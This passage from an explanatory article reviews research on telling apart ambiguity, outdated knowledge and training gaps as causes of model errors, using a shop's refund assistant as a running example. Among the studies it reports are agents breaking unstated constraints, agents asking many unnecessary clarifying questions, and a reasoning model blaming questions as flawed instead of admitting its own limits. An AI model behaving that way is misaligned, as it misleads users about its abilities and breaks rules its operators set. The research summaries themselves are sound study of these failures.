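| Ambiguous | 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The split distinguishes the last two rows, which have the same total entropy. But the unfamiliar input still gets 0.72 bits of "data uncertainty", although nobody knows whether it is ambiguous. This is because many of the equally likely probabilities are near 50%.

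Ordinary training can't teach a network the sum a + b, since multiplying a and b by ten leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Malinin and Gales therefore trained the network to give a tight cluster at the correct corner for familiar images and a flat distribution for unfamiliar ones. This requires training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, either synthetic or from another dataset. That would be awkward for the shop, because if it had thought to collect gift-card tickets as unfamiliar examples, it could have labelled them "no" instead.

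In one experiment, the researchers added heavy noise to the MNIST digits used for training and testing, making many hard to read. They checked how well different scores separated these digits from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Score | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement between runs of one network with random parts switched off | 0.99 | 0.79 |
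| Mutual information in a Prior Network | 0.995 | 0.22 |
| Differential entropy of a Prior Network | 1.00 | 0.998 |

Differential entropy directly measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, and the noise barely worsened its performance. Mutual information, the distributional term in the equation, did much worse than guessing because it rated the noisy digits as stranger than the foreign characters. A score with a good theoretical interpretation can still fail in practice, so a team has to test each one.

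The experiments also separated only two kinds of uncertainty, because Malinin and Gales used a single trained network, which leaves out model uncertainty. Like density in the Dirty-MNIST experiment, even a perfect distributional score couldn't distinguish a training gap from world shift.

### Scores that rise and fall together

If two scores measure different kinds of uncertainty, each should sometimes be high when the other is low. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this with 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce several possible predictions, so the researchers could split their entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

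Some correlation is unavoidable because the images that people disagree about are also rare in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary network's entropy and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting slightly corrupted photographs and was unrelated to disagreement between human labellers, as a measure of unfamiliarity should be. However, it was the only score tuned on corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level. The feature-density method that had worked almost perfectly in the Dirty-MNIST experiment came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. No score predicted human disagreement well, and the best rank correlation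 was 0.46.

A smaller study of digit and clothing images shows how an ambiguity score and an unfamiliarity score can complement each other. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) trained classifiers on both ordinary and ambiguous images, so that ambiguous images were familiar. They then tested 16 detectors on several kinds of difficult input. Each AUROC below measures how well a detector distinguishes one of these kinds from ordinary digits.

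| Detector | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Pictures of clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Distance from the training images' features | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Error in rebuilding the image | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Entropy was best at detecting ambiguous digits, but it also rose for images of clothes, as in the Dirty-MNIST experiment. Distance detected clothes very well but did worse than chance on ambiguous digits, which tended to score as more typical than ordinary ones. An image with high entropy and a short distance is therefore a good candidate for ambiguity.

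How well reconstruction error works depends on the data. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.49 when Weiss and colleagues trained on images of clothes and tested on digits, apparently because a network that has learned to reconstruct clothes can also reconstruct simpler shapes.

High entropy is also a poor sign of ambiguity when few inputs are ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 images with the highest entropy in MNIST's ordinary test set and judged only 18 of them to be possibly ambiguous. The other 282 (94%) were either not valid digits or clear digits that were hard for the classifier.

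### Later results and tests against known uncertainty

Newer studies report very different correlations between aleatoric and epistemic scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one model. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which calculated the two scores separately, found a rank correlation of only 0.05 in object tracking. Its aleatoric score was higher for poorly detected objects, and its epistemic score was lower for larger models, as one would expect.

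*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that a high correlation between epistemic and aleatoric scores doesn't prove that a method has failed, because the two kinds of uncertainty may really occur together in the data. But the correlation also depends on how the network was trained. In one comparison, an epistemic score had a correlation of 0.99 with aleatoric uncertainty in a pretrained network and 0.31 in one trained from scratch.

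A low correlation between the two scores doesn't prove that they separate the two kinds of uncertainty either, since a random number is also uncorrelated with aleatoric uncertainty. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to produce the two scores. In one set of runs, the correlation between them was only about 0.2, but the score for the model's ignorance had a correlation of at most 0.03 with the model's errors. The paper also cites a proof that no calculation from the output probabilities alone can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. This fits the example of the coin and the Swahili word, where the model should give 50–50 in both cases.

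A better test compares each score with the true amount of uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, made this possible by taking real inputs from 13 datasets and generating the answers from known random processes. They could then calculate which answers remained plausible after the model had seen its training data. For predictions of a number, with squared error as the penalty, the true epistemic uncertainty is

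variance of the plausible values + (their average − the model's prediction)²

Suppose the shop's model predicts that a parcel will take 13 days. Given the training data, the plausible values for the expected time have an average of 10 days and a variance of 4. The true epistemic uncertainty is that variance plus the square of the 3-day gap between the prediction and the average, or 4 + 3² = 13. If the members of an ensemble all predict about 13 days, with a variance of 0.25, that variance would put the uncertainty at only 0.25, because the members share the same bias.

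Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods and found that most gave scores that followed the variance term more closely than the full uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which model a range of possible functions, came closest to the true values. The tests used tables of data and numerical predictions, so the ranking may not hold for images or text.

### Varying the wording, the model and the sampling

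Language models make the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty harder to apply. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it too crude for them, because it can obscure whether uncertainty comes from the input or from how the network represents it. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, propose three scores instead. Each one changes a single part of the process, collects five answers and calculates their semantic entropy:

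- For "input ambiguity", another model writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model under test answers each one.
- For "knowledge gaps", the researchers train five small sets of added weights, called adapters, with different random seeds. The model answers the original question once with each adapter.
- For "decoding randomness", the model answers the same question five times while choosing its words partly at random.

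The researchers measured how well each score predicted errors on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the AUROCs.

| What varies | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Random choice of words | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

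On TriviaQA, the paraphrase score helped predict errors, but this doesn't mean that ambiguity caused them. Paraphrases keep the question's meaning, so they omit the same information. Five paraphrases of the headphones ticket would all lack the purchase date. If the refund assistant answered "yes" to each, the score would be zero and the ticket would look clear. Input clarification ensembling, the method of Hou and colleagues, avoids this problem by adding a different detail to each version.

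A clear question can also get a high score. One of the paper's examples is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The question gives a country and an exact date, yet its paraphrases led to different answers and a score of 0.72. The model probably didn't know the answer well, so small changes in wording changed its guess. The score measures sensitivity to wording, which can come from ambiguity or from poor recall.

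The knowledge-gap score did no better than chance (0.50) on TriviaQA, most likely because the five adapted models were too similar. They started from the same base model, and the researchers trained each adapter lightly, with one pass over the same data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests, five different output heads on a network gave a better signal of the model's ignorance than fifteen identical ones. The TriviaQA result is therefore evidence against this ensemble, but not against measuring knowledge gaps in general.

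On GSM8K, Gemma's paraphrase score was well below chance, so its wrong answers tended to be more consistent than its right ones. Taparia and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors often come from confident mistakes. The grading may also have contributed, since the paper describes two rules for marking an answer correct. The rule in the main text is based on how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, while the rule in the appendix is based on whether the two answers imply each other.

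The paraphrase and word-choice scores together were quite good at sorting TriviaQA questions by risk of error. The researchers grouped the questions as low, medium or high on each score. The model was wrong on 17% of questions that were low on both and 83% of those that were high on both. The researchers didn't check what caused the errors, so this result supports using the scores to choose cases for review but not to name the failure type.

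Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that scores based on consistency or ensembles are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only if the question is unambiguous. In experiments on ambiguous questions, the performance of such scores fell almost to chance.

### Having a second model read the answers

The content of a model's answers may reveal more about the cause of its uncertainty than the amount of variation between them. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example of a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and said he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and said he took office in July. The model evidently knew the facts, and the disagreement came from the phrase "in 1920".

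Their method first collects ten answers to each question and keeps the questions whose answers have an entropy above 0.89 bits. With two competing answers, a 6–4 split passes this threshold and a 7–3 split just misses it. A second language model then receives the question and all ten answers, which the prompt attributes to someone called Tom, and classifies the problem as an unclear question, Tom's lack of knowledge, or both. The prompt uses a fictional person because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

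The researchers had no correct labels to compare these decisions with, so they used a model to clarify each question, collected ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. If the second model's decisions were right, entropy should fall most for the questions it had classified as unclear.

| Second model's decision | AmbigQA, Llama-3-8B | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | OpenBookQA, Llama-3-8B | OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 |
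|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question unclear | 37% | 42% | 67% | 28% |
| Both | 28% | 32% | 54% | 24% |
| Knowledge missing | 24% | 30% | 52% | 24% |

The order is as predicted, so the decisions are probably somewhat informative. But clarification also helped a lot when the second model had found only missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the two causes differed by just 4 points.

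The clarification prompt may explain part of this, because it calls for conditions or explanations "grounded in real-world facts", which can supply knowledge the model lacked. The "never refunds gift cards" example in the section on ambiguity has the same problem. Chance probably contributed too. Some questions pass an entropy threshold because their ten answers happened to disagree unusually often, so ten new answers to the unchanged question would tend to disagree less. Collecting those new answers would show how much of the fall was due to clarification.

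The check may also be partly circular. The clarifying prompt includes an instruction to leave clear questions unchanged. If the clarifying and diagnosing models tend to classify the same questions as unclear, the questions labeled "unclear" will also be the ones that change most. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that their check is indirect and can't measure accuracy precisely.

When the second model finds a knowledge gap, it also names the missing fact or concept. The researchers tested this part of the method more directly by searching the web for a passage about each concept and adding it to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, rose from 30% to 72%, and its accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 37% to 74%. When a model wrote the passage instead, chemistry accuracy barely rose (from 34.9% to 35.3%), so much of the benefit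 seems to have come from the web pages.

Adding a fact also doesn't fix every error. The researchers inspected 40 uncertain questions by hand and found that 23 answers were still wrong after the fact was added, usually because of faulty logic or calculation. The method misses all confident errors, because it starts with questions on which the ten answers disagree. If the refund assistant approves the coat return all ten times, that ticket isn't sent to the second model.

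### ConfuseBench and the habit of asking for clarification

Direct tests need cases whose causes are known. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built ConfuseBench, a benchmark of such cases, in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*. Its 650 cases come from five datasets covering general questions, assistants and the use of software tools. In each dataset, 50 cases lack a necessary document, 50 are ambiguous and 30 are too hard for the model.

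The researchers determined the cause of each failure by changing the input. If a model failed even with the right documents, they attributed the failure to its ability. If it succeeded with the documents but failed after they removed some, they attributed the failure to missing documents. They created most of the ambiguous cases by having GPT-4o remove details from a clear question, and kept the result if a model failed on the vague version but succeeded after a clarification.

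Each tested model then had to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step. Qwen2.5-72B did best, choosing correctly 55% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for Llama-3-70B. Always asking the user would have been correct 38% of the time.

| Model | Missing documents found | Ambiguous cases found | Ability failures found | Share of "ambiguous" verdicts that were right |
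|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12% | 97% | 2% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 94% | 10% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 85% | 14% | 41% |

Llama-3-70B found nearly every ambiguous case only because it called almost everything ambiguous. The last column matters more to someone reading a verdict. Before hearing from the model, the chance that a case is ambiguous is 38%. After the model says "ambiguous", it is about 40%, so the verdict adds almost nothing. (The figures for GPT-4o imply an overall accuracy of about 41%, not 49%, so they may come from a different run.)

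One of the paper's examples suggests how this can happen. A user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the search returns a document about classes in London. The model responds with a question about whether the user means London, although the request was clear and answering it required a better document.

Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model write a follow-up question before naming the cause. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model probably hasn't understood it. If the follow-up has a single factual answer, the model needs a document, and if it has several possible answers, the model needs to ask the user. To tell the last two cases apart, the researchers give the model one plausible answer and ask it for another. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London". If it lacks the fact needed to answer,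 it tends to repeat the answer it was given.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61% and Llama-3-70B's from 41% to 55%. GPT-4o would still name the wrong cause in about four cases out of ten.

### Flawed questions and a model's own limits

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a larger and more recent test with more than 3,500 questions. Some are answerable, while others have missing information or no objective answer. A model must either answer the question or label it as flawed ("data uncertain") or beyond the model's abilities ("model uncertain"). Models had no access to search or other tools.

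The benchmark scores the two kinds of "uncertain" separately. For flawed questions, recall is the share that the model labels as flawed. Precision compares this with the share of answerable questions that the model failed and wrongly called flawed. The F1 score combines recall and precision. The score for the model's own limits is calculated the same way, with the two kinds of question swapped. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100, for 6 of the 18 models.

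| Model | Flawed questions, knowledge | Own limits, knowledge | Flawed questions, reasoning | Own limits, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 67 | 82 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 67 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 29 | 58 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70 | 49 | 60 | 90 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73 | 53 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 68 | 41 | 68 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash's F1 of 72 for flawed questions on knowledge tasks is only slightly better than the 67 a model would score by calling every question flawed. That model would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% for flawed questions, but its F1 for its own limits would be 0. A model that tossed a coin between the two labels would score 50 on both, and Gemini's average on knowledge tasks is also about 50. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the coin-tossing model would never answer a question, while Gemini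 answered 32% of the answerable knowledge questions correctly.

The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, was slightly more accurate on reasoning tasks than the Instruct version (80.0% against 78.9%). But it scored 0 for recognizing its own limits, while the Instruct version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may lead a model to treat every problem as solvable, so when it fails, it looks for a fault in the question. This doesn't happen to every reasoning model, as GPT-5 mini had the highest score for recognizing its own limits on reasoning tasks.

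Models make mistakes in both directions. In one question, the model must identify the joke that somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague. In another, Marissa makes three-quarters as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and the model must calculate how much they make together in a 12-hour day. Nobody can answer this without knowing how much Ruiz makes, but models often used a symbol for the missing amount and then called the problem too hard for them.

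The high scores on reasoning tasks may overstate what the models can do. The answerable problems came from mathematical olympiads, while the flawed ones were school-level or competition problems with a condition missing. A model could score fairly well just by sorting problems by apparent difficulty.

Training can help a model name the cause. The researchers rewrote maths problems to make some much harder and others incomplete, then trained two small Qwen models on 5,000 examples. A right answer or the right label earned 1 point, giving up on a solvable problem with the label "model uncertain" earned 0, and other mistakes lost 1 point. The 4-billion-parameter model's score for recognising its own limits rose from 23 to 54 on reasoning tasks and from 8 to 21 on knowledge tasks, and accuracy didn't fall.

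The newest models in the test were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may be better at naming the cause, but more accurate answers alone are no reason to assume they are. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 18 models on both kinds of task but had only middling scores for recognizing its own limits.

### Sorting cases and supporting a verdict

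Neither benchmark tested whether the world had changed since training. UA-Bench counts a missing fact as the model's own limit whether the fact dates from last week or from 1950. A model can't determine by itself whether the world has changed, because its scores for the coat ticket are the same in January and April. The probe for outdated facts can indicate that an answer has probably changed, but only a current source can confirm it. A second model with web access could find the new policy, but the team should check the policy and its date directly, because those are the evidence.

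Scores are more useful for deciding what to review first. Answers that vary across samples or paraphrases should come early because they are more often wrong. In a classifier, inputs far from the training data are good candidates for the dating rule, and familiar inputs with high entropy can go to the experts who test for ambiguity. The team should also review a random sample of confident answers, since the model was wrong on 17% of the TriviaQA questions with low scores on both measures.

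A language model's explanation is worth reading for the facts it mentions. If the refund assistant's explanation mentions that it needs the purchase date, the team knows which detail to add in the test for ambiguity. The team should then use the result of that test, rather than the explanation, to decide whether ambiguity caused the error.

Signals trained for one cause have usually done better than general formulas. The probe for outdated facts was trained on facts that had changed, and the Qwen models improved after training on incomplete problems. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the correlation between the ambiguity score and its human reference fell from 0.79 to 0.36 when the researchers removed the part of the network trained for ambiguity. A team with enough diagnosed cases could train a signal the same way.

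The shop could also check how far to trust an existing model's diagnoses. Suppose it runs the full tests on 200 randomly chosen errors and finds that 80 are due to ambiguity. If a model labels 150 of the 200 as ambiguous and 63 of those labels are correct, its "ambiguous" label is right 42% of the time, hardly better than the 40% expected from picking errors at random. If another model labels only 50 as ambiguous and 45 are correct, its label is right 90% of the time. The shop could reasonably accept the second model's "ambiguous" labels on similar tickets, but it would still need the full tests to find the ambiguous cases the model misses, as it missed 35 of the 80 here. It would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the mix of tickets changed.

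## Combining the tests and choosing a repair

The tests described so far work best in this order:

1. Replay the input, rebuild it from source and regrade the output, to rule out pipeline and grading errors.
2. Have qualified people answer from the same input, to find out whether it has a single right answer.
3. Date that answer and the first appearance of that kind of input, to find out whether either is newer than the training data.
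4. If neither is, look for the source of the training gap in the data, the labels, the objective and the model.

This order follows from the definitions. A team can't establish a training gap without knowing the right answer and its date. If the shop started with step 4, it could train the refund assistant on a hundred refused 20-day returns, see the coat answer improve, and wrongly conclude that January's training had left the case out. The undated headphones ticket has no single right answer whose date the shop could check. A team can gather the evidence in any order, since looking up a policy's date may take a minute and asking ten clerks may take an afternoon, but it should draw its conclusions in the order given here.

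| Result of the tests | Likely cause | First repair | Result that would overturn the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replay, rebuilt input or blind regrade differs from the original | Pipeline or grading error | Fix the software, label or grader | The answer is still wrong afterwards |
| Experts can defend several answers, and one missing detail settles the matter | Ambiguity | Ask for the detail or look it up | The model is still wrong when it has the detail |
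| The right answer or the kind of input is newer than the training data | World shift | Supply current facts or retrain on recent data | Records show that both are older than the training data |
| Both are older than the training data | Training gap | Add targeted examples or change the objective | The answer turns out to have changed after the cutoff |
| No single repair works | Joint causes, or an unknown one | Try repairs in pairs | One repair works in repeated runs |

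### An audit of 200 errors

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 of the assistant's answers at random in June, and its graders mark 200 of them wrong. In the first step, the shop traces 40 of these to pipeline or grading errors, which need no change to the model. It assigns each of the other 160 to a cause only if the tests point to that cause and the matching repair alone corrects the answer.

| Cause | Errors | Share of the 160 |
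|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 48 | 30% |
| World shift | 64 | 40% |
| Training gap | 36 | 22.5% |
| Unresolved | 12 | 7.5% |

The 95% margin of error for the world-shift share is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160) ≈ 0.08

So the share is 40%, give or take 8 points. This margin accounts for chance in which answers the shop drew, but not for mistakes in classifying them. The sample is too small to show that world shift is more common than ambiguity, because the 10-point difference has a margin of about 13 points.

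### Errors with two causes

For the 12 unresolved errors, the shop tries three repairs: adding the purchase date, adding the current policy, and further training on January's rules that the assistant never learned. No single repair corrects any of them, but pairs of repairs correct nine.

Six of the nine need both the date and the policy. One of these customers bought a coat 20 days ago but didn't say so. With only the date, the assistant applies the 30-day rule and says "yes". With only the policy, it still has to guess the date, and again says "yes". With both, it correctly says "no".

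The other three need both the policy and the training. The shop has always halved the return period for sale goods, but the training data left this out. A customer asks to return sale shoes bought 10 days ago. The assistant says "yes" if it has only the new policy, because it applies a limit of 14 days, or only the training on January's rule, because it applies a limit of 15. It needs both to apply the correct limit of 7 days and refuse the return.

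World shift therefore contributes to 73 of the 160 errors (46%), although it is the only cause of 64. The shop should report both figures. The remaining three errors stay unresolved because no pair corrects them.

Testing repairs one at a time can miss failures that need two repairs together, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*. They gave 24 arithmetic tasks to four agents, all running on a small language model, and corrupted one or two of the messages between them. Restoring one message at a time identified none of the repairs in the cases that needed two, but testing pairs as well identified the correct repairs in all 24. The researchers had planted the faults and kept the correct messages, so a real diagnosis will be harder. Testing combinations can also take many more runs, since three repairs have 7 possible combinations but five have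 31.

One cause can also have two alternative repairs. For example, the headphones customer's ticket could be repaired either by asking her for the date or by looking up her order.

### Asking for the missing detail

Asking a question is worthwhile only if the reply could change what the assistant does. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every reading of the request. For example, if a customer writes on 30 June that she bought a kettle in May, the assistant can refuse the return without asking for the exact date, because every date in May is outside the 14-day limit. The agent should ask if each reading is feasible but no single action suits them all. If the request is infeasible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to it.

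Agents often fail to ask when they should. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context). The researchers took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) either vague or missing. They ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and broke none of the original constraints, including any the researchers had removed from the request.

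Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate how often they would have succeeded with one, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's success rate on the complete request.

| Affected part of the request | Success when vague | Estimate with replies | Success when missing | Estimate with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
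| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete requests, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. If they had asked in every run, the estimates would also be 76.5%, so the whole shortfall comes from runs where they didn't ask. In three of the harnesses, agents asked in only about one run in ten on average. The estimates may still be too high for real users, who can give incomplete replies.

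When the constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a constraint in every one. An agent is unlikely to ask about a rule when nothing indicates that the rule exists. The shop should therefore supply its own rules and have the agent ask about facts that only the customer knows.

Prompting an agent to consider whether a request is complete helps somewhat. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models rate a request's completeness separately from their confidence in the next action, and ask for clarification when the request seemed incomplete. The average F1 score for asking at the right times rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks. However, half of the test tasks lacked a detail, so an agent that always asked would score 0.67 on both. Across five benchmarks, the agents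 also completed slightly fewer tasks than with a prompt that requested only a confidence rating (27.0% versus 28.6%). Matsnev suggests that the agents devoted too much of their reasoning to whether the request was complete.

Training works better, but it can still produce many unnecessary questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested this in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* with questions about financial tables. When its prompt let it choose whether to ask for clarification, a 7-billion-parameter model did so for 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. The researchers then trained the model with rewards for asking when a question was ambiguous and for getting replies that made the correct answer more probable. Afterwards, it asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 tickets lacked a necessary date, the shop's assistant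 would ask 174 customers a useful question and 208 an unnecessary one.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. They tested it with five agents and simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without this training lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. In another test, success was highest with a moderate limit on the number of questions.

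The same study shows why diagnosis should come first. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of the vague requests, and on only 18% when it received the customer's full intentions at the start. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than vagueness, and better questions would not have fixed them.

### Comparing the costs of repairs

Every repair has a cost, and most can cause new errors.

| Repair | Main cost | How it can fail |
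|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | An extra message, often an unnecessary one | The customer doesn't know or doesn't reply |
| Hand the ticket to a clerk | Staff time for each ticket | The clerk lacks the detail too |
| Retrieve current facts | A lookup for each answer | The software fetches an old page |
| Retrain on recent data | New labels, training and testing for each update | Accuracy falls on other inputs |
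| Add targeted examples | Finding and labelling rare cases | The model learns a shortcut |
| Change the objective | New scoring rules and a full retest | Behaviour changes on unrelated tickets |

For the 64 world-shift errors, retrieval is probably the best first repair, because the new return period is a single fact on a known page. When the policy changes again, the shop only has to edit that page. Retraining is better when the change can't be written down as a few facts, such as when a new scanner alters every image a medical classifier receives. Sometimes adding a missing column is enough, as in the census tests.

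The shop needs targeted examples for the 36 training gaps. If its audit of the objective shows that the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, it has to change the scoring first.

Handing tickets to clerks is often the quickest repair, but how long it stays worthwhile depends on the number of tickets. Suppose the shop receives 500 gift-card tickets a month and each costs $3 of a clerk's time. Collecting examples, retraining and retesting would cost $6,000 and pay for itself in four months. With 50 tickets a month it would take more than three years, and the shop might as well leave them to the clerks.

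### What a retrained model can lose

A retrained model can get worse at inputs the old one handled well. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant only on wholesale tickets, and its accuracy on them rises from 60% to 80%. The retraining doesn't penalize the model for changing its answers to private customers, and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 85%. If private customers send four-fifths of all tickets, overall accuracy is 84% both before and after, so the overall score would not show the harm.

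Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive a limit on how much a model's error on its original population can change. The derivation goes from the old model's error to the new model's error in four steps. With some invented training errors added to the example, these are:

| From | To | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's error on private customers (10%) | Its error on its own training tickets (8%) | 2 points |
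| Old model's training error (8%) | New model's error on its wholesale training tickets (18%) | 10 points |
| New model's training error (18%) | Its error on wholesale customers in general (20%) | 2 points |
| New model's error on wholesale customers (20%) | Its error on private customers (15%) | 5 points |

The total change can't be larger than the sum of these differences, which is 19 points. The actual change is 5 points, so the limit can be very loose. The first and third differences are the gaps between each model's training error and its error on new cases. The second combines the effects of changing the data and changing the model. The fourth is the effect of moving the new model back to the original customers.

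A team without recent labels for the original population can't measure the last difference directly. TRACE estimates a limit on it from how far apart the two sets of inputs are and how much the new model's output changes when an input changes slightly. It also measures how much the two models' outputs differ on the new inputs.

The researchers tried a simplified score on 20 candidate replacements for a photograph classifier, each trained further on sketches. The score perfectly separated the candidates that did much worse on photographs from the rest (an AUROC of 1.00). But a simple score based on the model's confidence reached 0.98, so the test gives little reason to prefer TRACE.

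In another experiment, the researchers compared two ways of choosing paintings for further training. They favour one because it kept the model's outputs more stable, but it ended with the larger change in error on photographs (5.11 against 4.48).

TRACE assumes that the right answers stay the same, so it doesn't cover relationship shift. After the March policy change, the shop wants the new model to answer January's coat ticket differently. The shop should therefore relabel old tickets under the current policy before using them to test a replacement. With a few hundred relabelled tickets from private customers, it could measure the new model's accuracy for those customers directly.

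### Testing a repair against an untreated group

A language model may correct an answer by chance when it runs again, especially if the team chose the ticket because the first answer was wrong. A test of a repair therefore needs an untreated group:

1. Set aside some of the diagnosed errors before designing the repair, along with a random sample of tickets the assistant answered correctly.
2. Run each of these tickets several times with the repair and several times without it.
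3. Run them again with a placebo, such as an unrelated rule of the same length.
4. Subtract the success rate of the untreated or placebo runs, whichever is higher, from the success rate with the repair.

Suppose the shop sets aside 32 of its 64 world-shift errors and adds the 14-day limit to the prompt. The assistant is then right in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for both the untreated and placebo runs, a gain of 75 points. For all 64 errors, that would mean about 48 fewer errors per 1,000 tickets. But if the longer prompt also makes 2% of the 800 correct answers wrong, it adds 16 errors, and the net reduction is only about 32 errors.

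Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, examined 536 failures by teams of language-model agents. When they reran the tasks without any repair, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. Yet none of the three methods that restarted the whole task solved more than 6.9% of the cases within three attempts, so many reruns must have replaced one failure with another. A repair aimed at the suspicious step solved 20% in one attempt. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested another plausible repair. Bad arithmetic was the most common failure, but sending those steps to a calculator didn't do significantly better than a plain retry (p = 0.17).

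For an agent, the placebo can be its original action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run to the point just before a chosen step, replace one action and let the agent continue. From the resulting success rate, they subtract the rate when the agent repeats its original action from the same point. On 62 failures that rarely corrected themselves, the best of 13 diagnosing models raised success by 51 points. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair doesn't have to be at the step where the failure began.

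A replay with nothing changed is also worth checking against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a team can't tell from a log whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside the cause, so it has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. They restored copies of 24 saved states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states, or for 20 when tools failed more often. This happened because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. The final grades were the same anyway, but a team that compared the copies only with one another would have missed the difference.

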